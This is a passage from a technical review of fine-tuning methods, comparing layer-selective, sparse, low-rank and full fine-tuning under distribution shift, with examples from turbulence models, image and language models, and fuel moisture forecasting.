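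Now suppose the inputs stay the same but every label is multiplied by t. Replacing v with tv fits the new labels exactly. Changing only B can fail. If all the entries of v are positive, the network never produces a negative output, so no choice of B can reproduce labels whose sign has flipped. But if t is positive, multiplying B by t works just as well, so a change in the output doesn't always require changing the last layer.

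They then proved that full fine-tuning can do worse than tuning only the first layer. Their theorem concerns a linear network, without φ, and a target task whose inputs vary in a few directions absent from the source data. For some such tasks and some small target datasets, first-layer tuning reaches zero error on the whole target distribution with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Full fine-tuning has a higher error at every point in training, so early stopping would not close the gap. The theorem does not show how common such cases are.

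A smaller example shows how the damage arises. Suppose a model predicts v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), and all three weights equal 1 after pretraining. In every target example x₂ is zero, and the correct coefficient on x₁ is now 2. If we train both layers by gradient descent with small steps, v² − b₁² stays constant, so v and b₁ grow together until each reaches √2.

| Weights in training | v | b₁ | b₂ | Response to x₁ | Response to x₂ |
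|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both layers | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Last layer | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

All three versions fit the target examples perfectly but respond differently to x₂. If the response to x₁ changed because its sensor now reports half the true value, first-layer tuning is right. If it changed because the quantity to predict has doubled, last-layer tuning is right. Full fine-tuning is off by 0.41 in the first case and 0.59 in the second, while tuning the wrong single layer is off by 1 in either case. Tuning one layer is therefore better than full fine-tuning if that layer matches the change, and worse if it doesn't. More examples with x₂ = 0 would not show which method is better, just as more readings from one site cannot show how elevation should affect the adapted model.

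Lee and colleagues also looked for ways to choose layers automatically. Their most successful criterion, relative gradient norm (Auto-RGN), divides the length of the gradient for each weight matrix or set of biases by the length of those parameters. The ratios, rescaled to between 0 and 1, set each one's learning rate. Auto-RGN matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets, but its average gain was 0.8 points, less than a third of the gain from tuning only the best part of the network. Another criterion, Auto-SNR, freezes layers whose gradients are too noisy. It scored 17.3% on CIFAR-Flip, compared with 85.9% for full fine-tuning.

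The paper does not establish why these criteria fall short. One likely reason is that Auto-RGN mostly slows layers down instead of freezing them, so it keeps much of the freedom of full fine-tuning. Another is that a gradient measures how quickly the error on the target examples would fall, not which parameters need correcting. In the two-input example, v and b₁ have equal gradients at the start, whether the sensor or the predicted quantity has changed. The best results came from tuning each part separately and comparing the results on validation images. This takes one training run per part and works only to the extent that the validation images resemble those the model will be used on.

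### Retraining one layer for a new turbulent flow

Experiments on simulated fluids come closer to environmental forecasting. A simulation on a coarse grid misses the small eddies, so it needs an extra term for their effect on the large ones. In *Explaining the physics of transfer learning a data-driven subgrid-scale closure* (2022), Subel, Guan and colleagues trained a convolutional network to supply that term for two-dimensional turbulence. They published the work in 2023 as *Explaining the physics of transfer learning in data-driven turbulence modeling*.

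Subel and colleagues trained their 11-layer network on 2,000 snapshots of one flow, then retrained selected layers on 200 snapshots of another. They did this for three pairs of flows. The Reynolds number (Re) in the table measures a fluid's inertia relative to its viscosity, and a higher value means finer eddies. The wavenumber is the number of waves that fit into the domain, so the forcing that drives the flow acts on short waves at wavenumber 25 and on long waves at wavenumber 4.

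| Source flow | Target flow | Best layers to retrain | Worst single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decaying turbulence, Re = 32,000 | Forced turbulence, Re = 10,000 | 2 and 5 | 10 |
| Re = 1,000 | Re = 100,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Forcing at wavenumber 25 | Forcing at wavenumber 4 | 2 | 10 |

The researchers tried retraining every combination of one, two or three hidden layers, 129 for each pair of flows. They measured the correlation between the predicted and true terms, then ran the coarse simulation with each network and examined how energy was distributed across wavenumbers. Without retraining, the distribution was clearly wrong in all three target flows, mostly above wavenumber 10. Retraining the best layers brought it almost into line with the detailed simulation, and nearly matched the results of a network trained on 2,000 target snapshots.

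How much harm a poor choice of layer did varied. When the turbulence changed from decaying to forced, retraining only layer 10 left the simulation as poor as no retraining, while retraining only layer 2 left just a small error above wavenumber 40. When the forcing changed, even retraining layer 10 largely repaired the simulation, although its correlation was lower. The search stopped at three layers, so it did not show whether retraining all 11 on the same snapshots would have done as well.

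Retraining only layer 2 is a small change compared with retraining the whole network, but it still adjusts about 102,000 of the 926,000 kernel weights, or 11%. The 200 snapshots provide 3.3 million values for this, because each one gives the correct term at 16,384 grid points. Neighbouring points are correlated, but this is still much more data than 704 readings of a pine dowel.

To explain why retraining layer 2 worked, Subel and colleagues treated the kernels as filters. Sliding a kernel across an image multiplies the strength of each wavelength by a fixed factor, given by the kernel's Fourier transform. Some kernels in the trained network passed only long waves, some only short waves, and some a band in between. In all three pairs, the correct term differed between source and target at large scales. Retraining layer 2 turned a few nearly inactive kernels into filters for long waves, while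 retraining layer 10 produced no such filters.

From this they built a procedure in four steps:

1. Compare how the inputs and outputs of the source and target systems are spread across wavelengths.
2. Add random perturbations to the weights of each candidate layer, and compute how the error on target data responds. Prefer layers for which the error stays low and varies smoothly.
3. Retrain those layers, and check whether their outputs now reflect the differences found in the first step.
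4. Inspect the kernels that changed most, and check that they filter the wavelengths that needed correcting.

The first two steps require no retraining, so they could in principle be used to choose the layer in advance. However, Subel and colleagues demonstrated them on three pairs for which they already knew which layer to choose. They also acknowledge that there is no complete theory of which layers learn which scales best, so comparing wavelengths is not enough to choose a layer. They expect the preference for shallow layers to be at least partly specific to their flows and network.

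In *Fourier analysis of the physics of transfer learning for data-driven subgrid-scale models*, Darman, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) applied the same ideas to an idealised ocean with two layers of water. Two of them had also worked on the earlier study. They trained a nine-layer network on 40,000 samples of a flow with round eddies, then adapted it to a flow with larger eddies and two flows with narrow jets. They retrained only layer 2, using 2% or 10% of the target data. The errors in the predicted term and in its spread across wavelengths both fell with each increase in data. In full simulations, the adapted network improved the distribution of energy for two of the three target flows and matched the unadapted network for the third.

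Darman and colleagues' choice of layer 2 agrees with the turbulence study but does not confirm its result, because they chose the layer beforehand and reported no comparison with other layers. Their analysis supports the explanation more than the choice, because many kernels had shifted towards longer waves after retraining, as in the earlier flows.

Correcting only part of a network can also leave more error than fine-tuning all of it. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) studied networks that replace expensive physical simulations, and tested them on shapes absent from the training data. One method froze every pretrained weight and trained added modules amounting to 5% of the parameters. With 1,000 target samples, its error was 0.0412, compared with 0.0387 for full fine-tuning. When the target also differed in how the simulation handled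 the transition to turbulence, the advantage of full fine-tuning grew from 0.0024 to 0.0043 under one way of allocating the samples and shrank from 0.0025 to 0.0009 under another. These figures come from a single draw of the data, and they don't support a simple rule that a larger shift requires changing more of the network.

### Predicted in advance or explained afterwards

The case for matching is strongest if someone can name the right layer before trying the others. Lee and colleagues call the success of tuning early layers on corrupted images counterintuitive, and they offered their causal account after they had the result. Their classification of the natural shifts is also open to question. They class the hospital images as close to an input change and the satellite images as close to a subgroup change, which fits the results, but satellite images of different regions can also differ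 in light and ground colour. Someone who had classed that shift as an input change would have tuned the wrong end of the network. The experimenters knew the location in advance only in the experiment with added noise, where they had put the change inside the network themselves.

Subel and colleagues found their layer by search and explained it afterwards, while Darman and colleagues chose theirs in advance and did not test the alternatives. None of these studies reports predicting the best layer for a natural change and then testing it against the others. Time-warping comes closer, since Hirschi used theory to choose the biases and compared the result with other methods, though only at Slapout.

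*Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) shows why the check matters, although it studies repairing an image classifier's mistakes rather than transfer. An earlier version used a diagnostic to pick three layer groups and presented their success as evidence that the diagnostic finds the layers to repair. The revised version tested all 35 ways of choosing three groups out of seven. The group with the largest gradients was a good target but not the best, and retraining the lowest-ranked groups added 13 to 20 errors. The diagnostic was more useful for ruling out bad choices than for finding the best. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) puts the steps in a better order for robot-control models. It applies controlled changes in appearance, layout, objects and instructions, and examines whether a diagnostic predicts which regions of the network will need the most adaptation.

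### What one has to know about the causes

Causal theory can also specify what knowledge would justify such a prediction. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) studies when mechanisms learned from source data can be used in a target task. Determining this requires knowing which variables directly cause which others in each task and which mechanisms the tasks share.

In their simplest example, the source outcome is X₁ − X₂ plus noise, and the target outcome is X₃ − X₂ plus the same kind of noise. The relation between the outcome and any given set of inputs differs between the tasks, so a search for a stable correlation finds none. But someone who knows the causes of each outcome, and that both tasks subtract one cause from the other, can learn subtraction from the source data alone and then use X₃ in place of X₁.

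The same knowledge determines how fast the error falls in longer chains of mechanisms. With N source examples and n target examples, the part of the error bound due to shared mechanisms shrinks like 1/N, and the part due to mechanisms that differ shrinks like 1/n. Since N is usually far larger than n, almost all the remaining error comes from the mechanisms that differ.

When the causal structure is unknown, one can build a predictor for every possible structure and keep whichever does best on held-out target data. The simple example needs at most 98 predictors. For a target with T variables, the search adds a term to the error bound that grows like √(T³ log T/n), so it is practical when a short chain of known mechanisms is enough. In simulations where the data recorded the intermediate steps, the search matched a method given the true structure after about five target examples. It needed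 about 15 when there were no intermediate steps. When the target required an operation absent from the source, the search did no better than learning from target data alone.

These guarantees assume that the variables take a limited set of values, that no hidden factor affects several of them, and that every combination of values can occur. Data from a single weather site violate the last assumption, because elevation, latitude and longitude never vary.

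The theory also treats each mechanism as either shared or different, which is too coarse for fuel moisture. A twig and a 10-hour stick respond differently to the same weather, so the theory would class their moisture mechanisms as different, and the source data would contribute nothing to learning the target mechanism. Transfer becomes possible only when the mechanism is split, as in the time-lag equation, into an equilibrium that both kinds of wood share and a response speed that differs between them.

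## Small subsets chosen by a fixed rule or from the data

Time-warping needs an equation for how wood dries, and Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's guarantees need a list of causes. Most people who fine-tune a network have neither, but many still train only a small subset of the parameters because they expect the restriction itself to protect what the network has learned. They choose the subset by a rule that is the same for every task, by a score computed on the target data, or at random.

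### Training only biases or normalisation parameters

In 2021, Ben Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg introduced BitFit, which trains only the biases of the language model BERT. They found that it could match full fine-tuning when the target dataset was small or medium-sized. A bias adds the same amount to a unit's sum for every input, so retraining the bias in a linear model could remove only a constant error. In a deep network, changing a bias also changes which inputs activate the unit, so the effect on the prediction varies with the input.

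Williams, Payeur and colleagues (2024) proved in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* that a wide enough network with fixed random weights can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs when only its biases are trained. They proved a similar result for recurrent networks that imitate dynamical systems.

One explanation is that biases can switch units off. Suppose a unit outputs max(0, w·x + b), and w·x never exceeds M. Setting b to −M makes the output zero for every input. A very wide layer of random units will almost certainly contain some that resemble the units of the desired network, and the biases can switch off the rest.

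BitFit can therefore succeed on a task even if the source and target don't differ in anything the biases represent, so its success isn't evidence of where they differ. Training only the biases also doesn't guarantee a simple model, because a wide network has many of them. The theorem guarantees little for a network of fixed size, such as the fuel moisture network, but even there BitFit would fit 305 numbers, while time-warping fits two.

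Normalisation layers offer another fixed rule. Such a layer subtracts a mean μ from a unit's signal, divides by a standard deviation s, and then applies two learned parameters, a scale γ and an offset β:

output = γ·(input − μ)/s + β.

Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, trained only the BatchNorm parameters γ and β in image classifiers whose other weights stayed random. Their deepest networks reached 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10, far higher than when they trained the same number of randomly chosen parameters elsewhere. Training had in effect disabled about a third of the random features, much as in the argument about biases. This rule cannot be applied to the fuel moisture network, which has no normalisation layers.

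Newer comparisons on pretrained language models are less favourable to BitFit, which trains only the biases. Kang, Kim and colleagues (*GEM*, 2026) tuned three models on seven language tasks. In the two smaller models, biases make up 0.04% to 0.08% of the parameters, and BitFit scored within 0.2 points of training a random 0.1% of the parameters. In the largest, Phi-2, biases make up only 0.009%, and BitFit averaged 81.0 against 85.3 for full fine-tuning. Xu and Zhang (*Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, 2024) found that the results also depend on the task. With the full training data and a model of 1.3 billion parameters, BitFit matched full fine-tuning at judging the sentiment of sentences (95.4% against 95.1%) but scored well below it at answering questions about a passage (75.8% against 81.2%).

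### Scoring parameters on the target data

The alternative is to choose the parameters using the target data. Most such methods run the pretrained model on target examples, compute the gradient g of the error with respect to each parameter θ, and score each parameter. They then train the highest-scoring parameters and freeze the rest.

| Method | Score | Which parameters it trains |
|---|---|---|
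| SAFT | Absolute value of g, after averaging g over the examples | The highest in the whole network |
| GPS | Absolute value of g | The highest few among the weights entering each unit |
| GaLLoP | Absolute value of g, divided by the absolute value of θ | The highest in the whole network |
| GEM | Same ratio as GaLLoP | The highest in each layer, with more places for some layers |
| BayesTune | Estimated scale of the parameter's departure from its pretrained value | The highest in the whole network |
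| SpaRTA | None | A random subset |

The argument for choosing parameters with large gradients is that a small change to them lowers the target error most. *SAFT* (Nguyen, Uhlich and colleagues, 2024) averages the gradients before taking the absolute value, so that a few unusual examples count for less. Gradient-based parameter selection (GPS) instead gives every unit some trainable weights, which spreads the changes through the network.

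In *GaLLoP*, Choudhary, Sulaıman and colleagues (2025) divide the size of the gradient by the size of the weight because they expect small weights to carry less of the pretrained knowledge. SAFT would rank a weight of 5 with a gradient of 2 above a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 1, but GaLLoP reverses the order because it scores them 0.4 and 2. Auto-RGN, from Lee and colleagues' work on surgical fine-tuning, used the same kind of ratio for whole groups of parameters.

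BayesTune, which Kim and Hospedales proposed in 2023, works differently. It treats each parameter as a random quantity centred on its pretrained value θ⁰, with probability density

exp(−|θ − θ⁰|/λ)/(2λ).

Each parameter has its own scale λ, and a second prior pushes every λ towards zero. If a parameter ends up a distance d from θ⁰, the density is highest when λ = d. A parameter therefore gets a large λ only if the data keep it away from its starting value despite the prior. This method uses information from all of training, whereas a gradient describes only the first step, but it requires a preliminary run in which every parameter can move.

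All these scores share a weakness when the target data come from one site. By the arithmetic in the earlier elevation example, if the site's rescaled elevation is e = 3, the gradient for the elevation weight is three times the gradient for the bias. A rule that picks large gradients will then choose the elevation weight ahead of the bias, although the data contain no information about the effect of elevation.

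Suppose also that the unit needs the same correction c everywhere. The table gives the correction the unit would receive at three elevations after training on the site at e = 3.

| Parameters trained | At e = 3 | At e = 1 | At e = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias only | c | c | c |
| Both | c | 0.4c | −0.2c |
| Elevation weight only, as the largest gradient suggests | c | 0.33c | −0.33c |

In this case, training one parameter chosen from the data does more harm elsewhere than training both. If the right correction were proportional to elevation, the last row would be correct. Dividing by the size of the weight doesn't solve the problem, because GaLLoP would still choose the elevation weight unless that weight were more than three times as large as the bias.

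### Results on shifted test sets

SAFT has the most direct evidence on distribution shift. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, on 16 ImageNet photographs of each class. SAFT changed about 150,000 of CLIP's 150 million parameters, or 0.1%. They tested the model on four other image collections with ImageNet's classes, none of which was used for training. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

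| Test images | No adaptation | Full fine-tuning | Random 0.1% | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.7 | 71.6 | 68.8 | 72.7 |
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 60.8 | 63.6 | 62.2 | 65.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 46.2 | 45.3 | 47.7 | 49.7 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that misled earlier classifiers) | 47.8 | 42.3 | 48.4 | 51.6 |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and other renditions) | 74.0 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 78.1 |
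| Average of the four shifted sets | 57.2 | 56.2 | 58.4 | 61.3 |

Compared with no adaptation, full fine-tuning improved accuracy on ImageNet but slightly lowered it on the shifted sets, while SAFT improved both. Nguyen and colleagues also applied the ImageNet-tuned models to ten unrelated image datasets, where average accuracy was 64.9% without adaptation, 61.7% after full fine-tuning and 66.7% after SAFT. On satellite images of land use, full fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 46.5% to 34.8%, while SAFT raised it to 49.6%.

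The language experiments used T5 and DeBERTa models, tuned on one dataset for each of five tasks and tested on datasets from other sources. SAFT changed between 0.025% and 0.05% of the parameters. It beat full fine-tuning on the datasets from other sources in all five tasks, by 1.4 to 2.1 points, but lost on the original datasets by 0.1 to 2.8 points. For sentiment analysis, the average on datasets from other sources was 58.3% with SAFT and 56.2% with full fine-tuning.

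These gains are small compared with the damage from the shift. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, full fine-tuning scored 89% on the original dataset and 46% on the shifted ones, and SAFT raised the score on the shifted ones only to 48%. The gains may also be somewhat overstated, because Nguyen and colleagues report the best shifted performance for each task. The share of parameters behind that result differs between tasks, so the test results may have influenced which share they chose.

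Choudhary and colleagues ran a newer and larger test with GaLLoP. They tuned LLaMA3 8B and Gemma 2B on one of eight sets of multiple-choice questions and tested them on the other seven. They trained between 0.24% and 1.85% of LLaMA3's parameters and between 0.37% and 2.86% of Gemma's. GaLLoP scored about ten points higher than SAFT on average, both on questions from the set used for tuning and on the other sets, though its lead narrowed at the largest share of trained parameters. With LLaMA3, it had the best combination of the two accuracies at every share. Its average accuracy on the other sets never fell below the untuned model's.

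The comparison with full fine-tuning is less clear. On Gemma, the two methods performed about equally well. On LLaMA3, full fine-tuning failed even on the questions used for training, and some of the tuned models output only the end-of-text marker. Because of this failure, the LLaMA3 results show little about how well full fine-tuning handles a shift.

Part of the shift was also in wording. Four of the question sets expect a reply such as "answer2", while others expect "option2", "solution2" or "ending2". When Choudhary and colleagues tuned Gemma with LoRA on a set that expects "option" replies, it replied "option1" to a science question whose choices were labelled "answer1" to "answer4". A method that changes the model less may score higher because the model still follows the instructions in the question. Following instructions is useful, but it is a different skill from predicting how twigs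 dry in another state. Choudhary and colleagues also used the original test set to choose when to stop training, which biases the reported accuracy on that set upward.

The two studies got conflicting results from training only the smallest weights. When Choudhary and colleagues did this with Gemma, it reached 50% to 70% on its own questions. When they trained only its largest weights, it reached 3% to 4%, no better than the untuned model. But in Nguyen and colleagues' test on CLIP, training the smallest weights gave a shifted average of 57.5%, worse than training a random subset.

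Rounding could explain part of the Gemma result. Choudhary and colleagues trained in a 16-bit number format with about two to three significant decimal digits. If the weights were also stored in that format, a step of 0.00002, the learning rate they used, would not change a weight near 0.1, because the sum would round back to the old value. The same step could change a weight near 0.001. Training the largest weights would then have barely changed the model, whatever those weights represent.

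### Random subsets as the control

A method such as SAFT restricts training to a small subset of parameters and chooses which ones to include. Training a random subset of the same size separates the two effects. If the random subset performs as well, the benefit comes from the restriction.

Rios, Dognin and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity May Be All You Need*, proposed SpaRTA, a method that trains a random subset of parameters. Each parameter has the same small chance of selection. The selected ones are trained along with the final classification layer, and the rest are frozen. On film reviews, training 0.05% of Mistral 7B gave 97.3% accuracy, compared with 97.4% for full fine-tuning, 97.1% for LoRA and 94.9% for training the final layer alone. On seven other language tasks, SpaRTA was again close to LoRA.

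That small share is still about 3.5 million fitted parameters for 25,000 reviews, or 140 per review. Training a random subset can evidently be enough to learn a task, but it is still a very flexible way to fit the data. Rios and colleagues did not compare SpaRTA with a selected subset or test it on shifted data, so their results alone can't show whether selection matters.

Kang and colleagues compared random and selected subsets of equal size. The table gives average scores over seven tasks, each tested on data of the same kind as the training data.

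| Parameters trained | OPT-125M | OPT-1.3B | Phi-2 (2.7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 67.2 | 77.0 | 85.3 |
| Random 0.1% | 66.3 | 75.0 | 84.2 |
| 0.1% with the largest gradients | 64.4 | 71.4 | 83.4 |
| 0.1% chosen by GEM | 68.9 | 77.5 | 85.5 |

Choosing parameters by gradient alone did worse than choosing them at random in all three models. GEM did better than random by 1.3 to 2.6 points. It chooses parameters by the ratio of gradient to weight, and it trains more of them in layers where these ratios are large overall and spread evenly over many weights.

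Most of GEM's advantage appears to come from that second step. Kang and colleagues also tried the ratio with the same number of parameters in every layer, on two tasks for each model. This version scored 0.7 to 4.0 points below the random subset in all six cases. The data were useful as a rough guide to which layers to change, which is closer to Lee and colleagues' approach than to picking individual weights.

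All the sparse methods fell further behind full fine-tuning on tasks that required more new learning. When Kang and colleagues tuned Phi-2 on school mathematics problems, full fine-tuning solved 53.4%, GEM 48.8% and a random subset 48.0%. On programming problems, the scores were 47.8%, 43.6% and 40.2%, respectively.

On shifted data in the CLIP table, the random control subset scored 2.3 points above full fine-tuning on average, and SAFT scored 2.9 points above the random subset. If these differences are taken at face value, a little under half of SAFT's gain over full fine-tuning came from training only a subset of the parameters, and the rest came from how SAFT chose them.

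But Xu and Zhang's work gives a reason to suspect that the control was too weak. Random subsets were poorly regarded in earlier research, which Xu and Zhang traced to learning rates (which set the size of each training step) that were too low. Suppose a prediction is the sum of D parameters, and training must raise it by 1. If only m of them can move, each has to move by 1/m, and the total distance is 1/√m. The squared error is also less curved when fewer parameters can move, so gradient descent stays stable for steps up to 2/m times the gradient. Training one parameter in a thousand therefore allows a learning rate a thousand times as high, and the solution is about 32 times as far away. An optimiser that keeps the low learning rate suited to full fine-tuning may never reach it.

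Their experiments support this. On CIFAR-10, the best learning rate was 0.00001 for full fine-tuning, 0.001 for a random 1% of the parameters, 0.01 for 0.1% and 0.1 for 0.01%. At those rates, accuracy fell only from 98.5% to 97.8% as fewer parameters were trained. With 1,000 training examples for each of 11 language tasks, training a random 0.1% of the parameters matched full fine-tuning in OPT models of all three sizes tested. In the largest, with 13 billion parameters, even training a random 0.001% came within 0.7 points of full fine-tuning.

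SAFT's default learning rate on CLIP was 0.000005. If Nguyen and colleagues also used that rate for the random subset, they may have trained it too little, which would fit its modest score on ImageNet itself. A small step reduces the error more in parameters with large gradients, so a low learning rate limits their training less. Retuning the rate could therefore shrink the part of SAFT's gain that seems to come from how it chooses parameters. It could also lower the random subset's accuracy on shifted data, because a model that moves further from its pretrained state can lose more of what it learned in pretraining.

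*Sparsity Outperforms Low-Rank Projections in Few-Shot Adaptation* (2025) compares sparse updates with low-rank updates, which are confined to a few directions. When training data are very scarce, its results are more mixed than its title suggests. On handwritten characters, sparse updates to 1% of the parameters scored 34.2%, and the best low-rank setting scored 32.8%. On images of blood cells, low-rank updates scored higher, at 47.8% against 46.5%.

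The same kind of control would be easy to run for time-warping. One could use the same grid search to fit two shifts to the candidate and output-gate biases instead. This would show how much of the result depends on the theory and how much on fitting only two numbers.

### The generalisation gap and test accuracy

Some researchers measure generalisation by the gap between a model's error on test data and its error on training data. A small gap means the model performs about as well on new examples as on those it has seen, but it may perform poorly on both. A model with a training loss of 0.30 and a test loss of 0.32 has a smaller gap than one with a training loss of 0.05 and a test loss of 0.25, but the second model makes better predictions on new data.

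*Beyond LoRA* (Cadenhead, McGee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 ways to fine-tune, using 10 pretrained models and 14 datasets, and reported both quantities. Its sparse methods are variants of LoRA. Ordinary LoRA trains both factors of its update BA. "Cheap LoRA" fixes A so that BA is zero outside r columns, and trains only B. It therefore changes only those few columns of the weight matrix.

A smaller gap often came with lower accuracy. A small image model tuned on photographs of office and household objects had a gap of 0.020 with Cheap LoRA and 0.485 with full fine-tuning, but full fine-tuning was more accurate, at 79.7% against 78.0%. With a larger image model on CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning had the smallest gap of all the methods and the lowest accuracy, 98.1%. With Llama3 8B on a test of reasoning about family relationships, Cheap LoRA had a slightly larger gap than full fine-tuning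 (2.69 against 2.53) but was more accurate, at 55.5% against 50.3%.

No method was best in every case, and the sparse variants were often a point or more below the best. Their clearest benefit was that they cut training time by 5% to 10% and peak memory by 5% to 15%.

Cadenhead and colleagues also derived upper bounds on the gap. For Cheap LoRA, the part of the bound that depends on the adaptation is proportional to

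√(r·Σn/N),

where N is the number of training examples and Σn adds up the output sizes of the layers. For ordinary LoRA, Σn becomes Σ(m + n), where m is a layer's input size. If every matrix is square, Cheap LoRA fits half as many numbers and this part of the bound is 29% smaller.

However, the bound is the same for a variant of LoRA that fixes A at random values and changes every column. The bound therefore depends on how many numbers training fits, and leaving most weights unchanged does not improve it. This favours time-warping, which fits two numbers, over tuning a million randomly chosen weights. But the bound assumes that test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, so it covers a new reading at Slapout but gives no guarantee for Colorado. The experiments also used no shifted test sets.

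### Learning the directions of change from several sources

The methods so far use a single target dataset to choose which parameters to change, and one dataset can't show how the task varies between settings. If the source data cover several settings, a network can learn that variation before it is adapted to the target.

Kirchmeyer, Yin and colleagues (2022) took this approach for physical systems in *Generalizing to New Physical Systems via Context-Informed Dynamics Model*. Their method, CoDA, gives each setting, or environment, the parameters

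θ = θ_c + Wξ.

In CoDA, all environments share the parameters θ_c and the matrix W, whose columns are directions in which the parameters can change. Each environment has its own short list of numbers, ξ, which sets how far to move in each direction. Training fits all three together. For a new environment, CoDA freezes θ_c and W and fits only ξ, which can take as little as one recorded trajectory.

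Time-warping has the same form. Its W has two columns, one with a 1 for every forget-gate bias and the other with a 1 for every input-gate bias, and ξ consists of the two shifts. Hirschi chose the columns from theory, while CoDA learns them. A learned column can involve many weights, so CoDA may change many parameters even though it fits few numbers. One version of CoDA adds a penalty that drives whole rows of W to zero, which keeps the corresponding parameters the same in every environment. The differences between environments then determine which parameters adapt.

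Kirchmeyer and colleagues examined how far this extends, using equations for predator and prey populations. They trained on versions with different values of two coefficients, then adapted to a fine grid of new values. The error was very low within the training range, stayed low just outside it, and rose further away. Restricting adaptation to learned directions evidently works well for variation similar in kind and size to that in the training environments, but does not keep error low far beyond it.

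The fuel moisture source data come from many locations but cover only one class of fuel. Trained on these data, CoDA would learn the directions in parameter space that capture how drying differs between places, which might not include the change from a stick to a log. To learn that change, it would need source data from several fuel classes. The Slapout study measured four classes, but all at one site.

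The table lists the methods by how they choose which parameters to change. "Same kind of data" means the tests cited here involved no deliberate shift between the adaptation and test data.

| Method | Who or what chooses | Chosen from | Parameters trained or changed | Shift in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-warping | The modeller | Theory of the task | 128 (0.6%), by two fitted numbers | Later period, same site |
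| BitFit | Fixed rule | Type of parameter | 0.009% to 0.08% in Kang and colleagues' models | Same kind of data |
| Normalisation only | Fixed rule | Type of parameter | All scales and offsets | Same kind of data |
| SAFT | Score | Gradients on target data | 0.1% (CLIP), 0.025% to 0.05% (language) | New image styles, image datasets and text sources |
| GPS | Score | Gradients on target data, unit by unit | A few weights per unit | Same kind of data |
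| GaLLoP | Score | Gradients on target data and pretrained weights | 0.24% to 2.86% | Other question sets and reply formats |
| GEM | Score and allocation by layer | Gradients on target data and pretrained weights | 0.1% | Same kind of data |
| BayesTune | Estimated scales | Training on target data | Set by the user | Same kind of data |
| SpaRTA | Chance | Nothing | About 0.04% to 5% | Same kind of data |
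| Cheap LoRA | Fixed rule | Position in the matrix | r columns per adapted matrix | Same kind of data |
| CoDA | Training | Several source environments | Possibly many, by a few fitted numbers | New coefficients, inside and outside the training range |

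## The case for fine-tuning most of the weights

The methods described so far restrict which parameters can change, or the directions in which they can move. People who fine-tune most of the weights think such a restriction works only if somebody has correctly located the difference between the two tasks. If not, more target data won't help, because the parameters that need correcting can't move. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with added noise, for example, retraining only the last layer could not repair a damaged first block.

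### Why let every layer move

A theory usually describes one difference between two tasks, but real tasks tend to differ in several ways. Twigs and logs dry at different speeds, and they probably also respond differently to rain and wind. A house also has a time lag, which depends on how much heat its walls store and how fast they lose it, but its windows affect how strongly it responds to the sun. A temperature model adapted to a new house by changing only the time lag would not account for different windows.

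Another argument is that training adjusts all the layers at once, so each comes to depend on the exact form of its neighbours' output. Yosinski and colleagues called this fragile co-adaptation in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014). They trained an eight-layer image classifier, froze its first few layers, reset the rest to random values and retrained those on the same images. Accuracy fell when the split between frozen and retrained layers was in the middle of the network, even though the frozen layers came from the same task. The new upper layers had failed to rediscover features that the old ones had developed jointly with the lower layers. When the lower layers could train too, accuracy recovered.

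This is good evidence against freezing half a network and retraining the other half from scratch, but weaker evidence against freezing when the trainable layers start from their pretrained values, since those layers are already adapted to the frozen ones. Time-warping is more exposed to the problem because it changes the LSTM's output, and the dense layers that receive that output cannot adjust.

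Supporters of full fine-tuning also point out that it can leave each parameter close to its original value. Adam, a common optimiser, changes each parameter by at most roughly the learning rate per step. At a learning rate of 0.00001, a thousand steps change a parameter by at most about 0.01, and early stopping may end training sooner.

### Full fine-tuning of a building model

In *GenTL*, Raisch, Goebel and colleagues (2025) chose full fine-tuning to forecast indoor temperature. They pretrained a three-layer LSTM on one simulated year from each of 450 Central European single-family houses, which varied in insulation, heat capacity, window size, floor area and city. The network predicts indoor temperature over the next four hours from the indoor and outdoor temperature, sunshine and the heating signal.

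They then fine-tuned the whole network separately for each of 144 other simulated houses, in three cities absent from the source data. Judging by its design, the network has about 320,000 parameters. Thirty days of data at 15-minute intervals give 2,880 readings, so fine-tuning adjusted about 110 parameters per reading, compared with 31 for full fine-tuning of the fuel moisture network.

Raisch and colleagues repeated this for each house with a month from each season, and tested on the rest of the year. They divided the average error by the error of a simple forecast that the temperature won't change, so a ratio above 1 means the model is worse than that forecast. The highest ratio for any of the 144 houses was 0.58. When they pretrained on a single house instead of all 450, 64 of 500 random pairs of source and target houses had a ratio above 1. Pretraining on all 450 gave a 42.1% lower RMSE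 on average.

A model can evidently still work in other seasons after all its parameters are fine-tuned on a month of data from one building. But the study compares broad and narrow source data, and it has no results for freezing layers or for the network before fine-tuning. Raisch and colleagues chose full fine-tuning because an earlier study had found it slightly better than freezing on a similar task.

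The test also made early stopping look safer than it is. The network kept for each house was the version with the lowest error on the test data, a choice that someone with only a month of readings could not make. The target houses' properties also fell within the range of the source houses', so the results do not cover unusual buildings.

### How fine-tuning can distort features

The main objection comes from Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. It applies to the common case where the target task needs a new output layer, which starts from random values or zero. While this layer is still wrong, training to reduce its errors also changes the layers below. Those changes suit the target examples but can worsen the network's response to other inputs.

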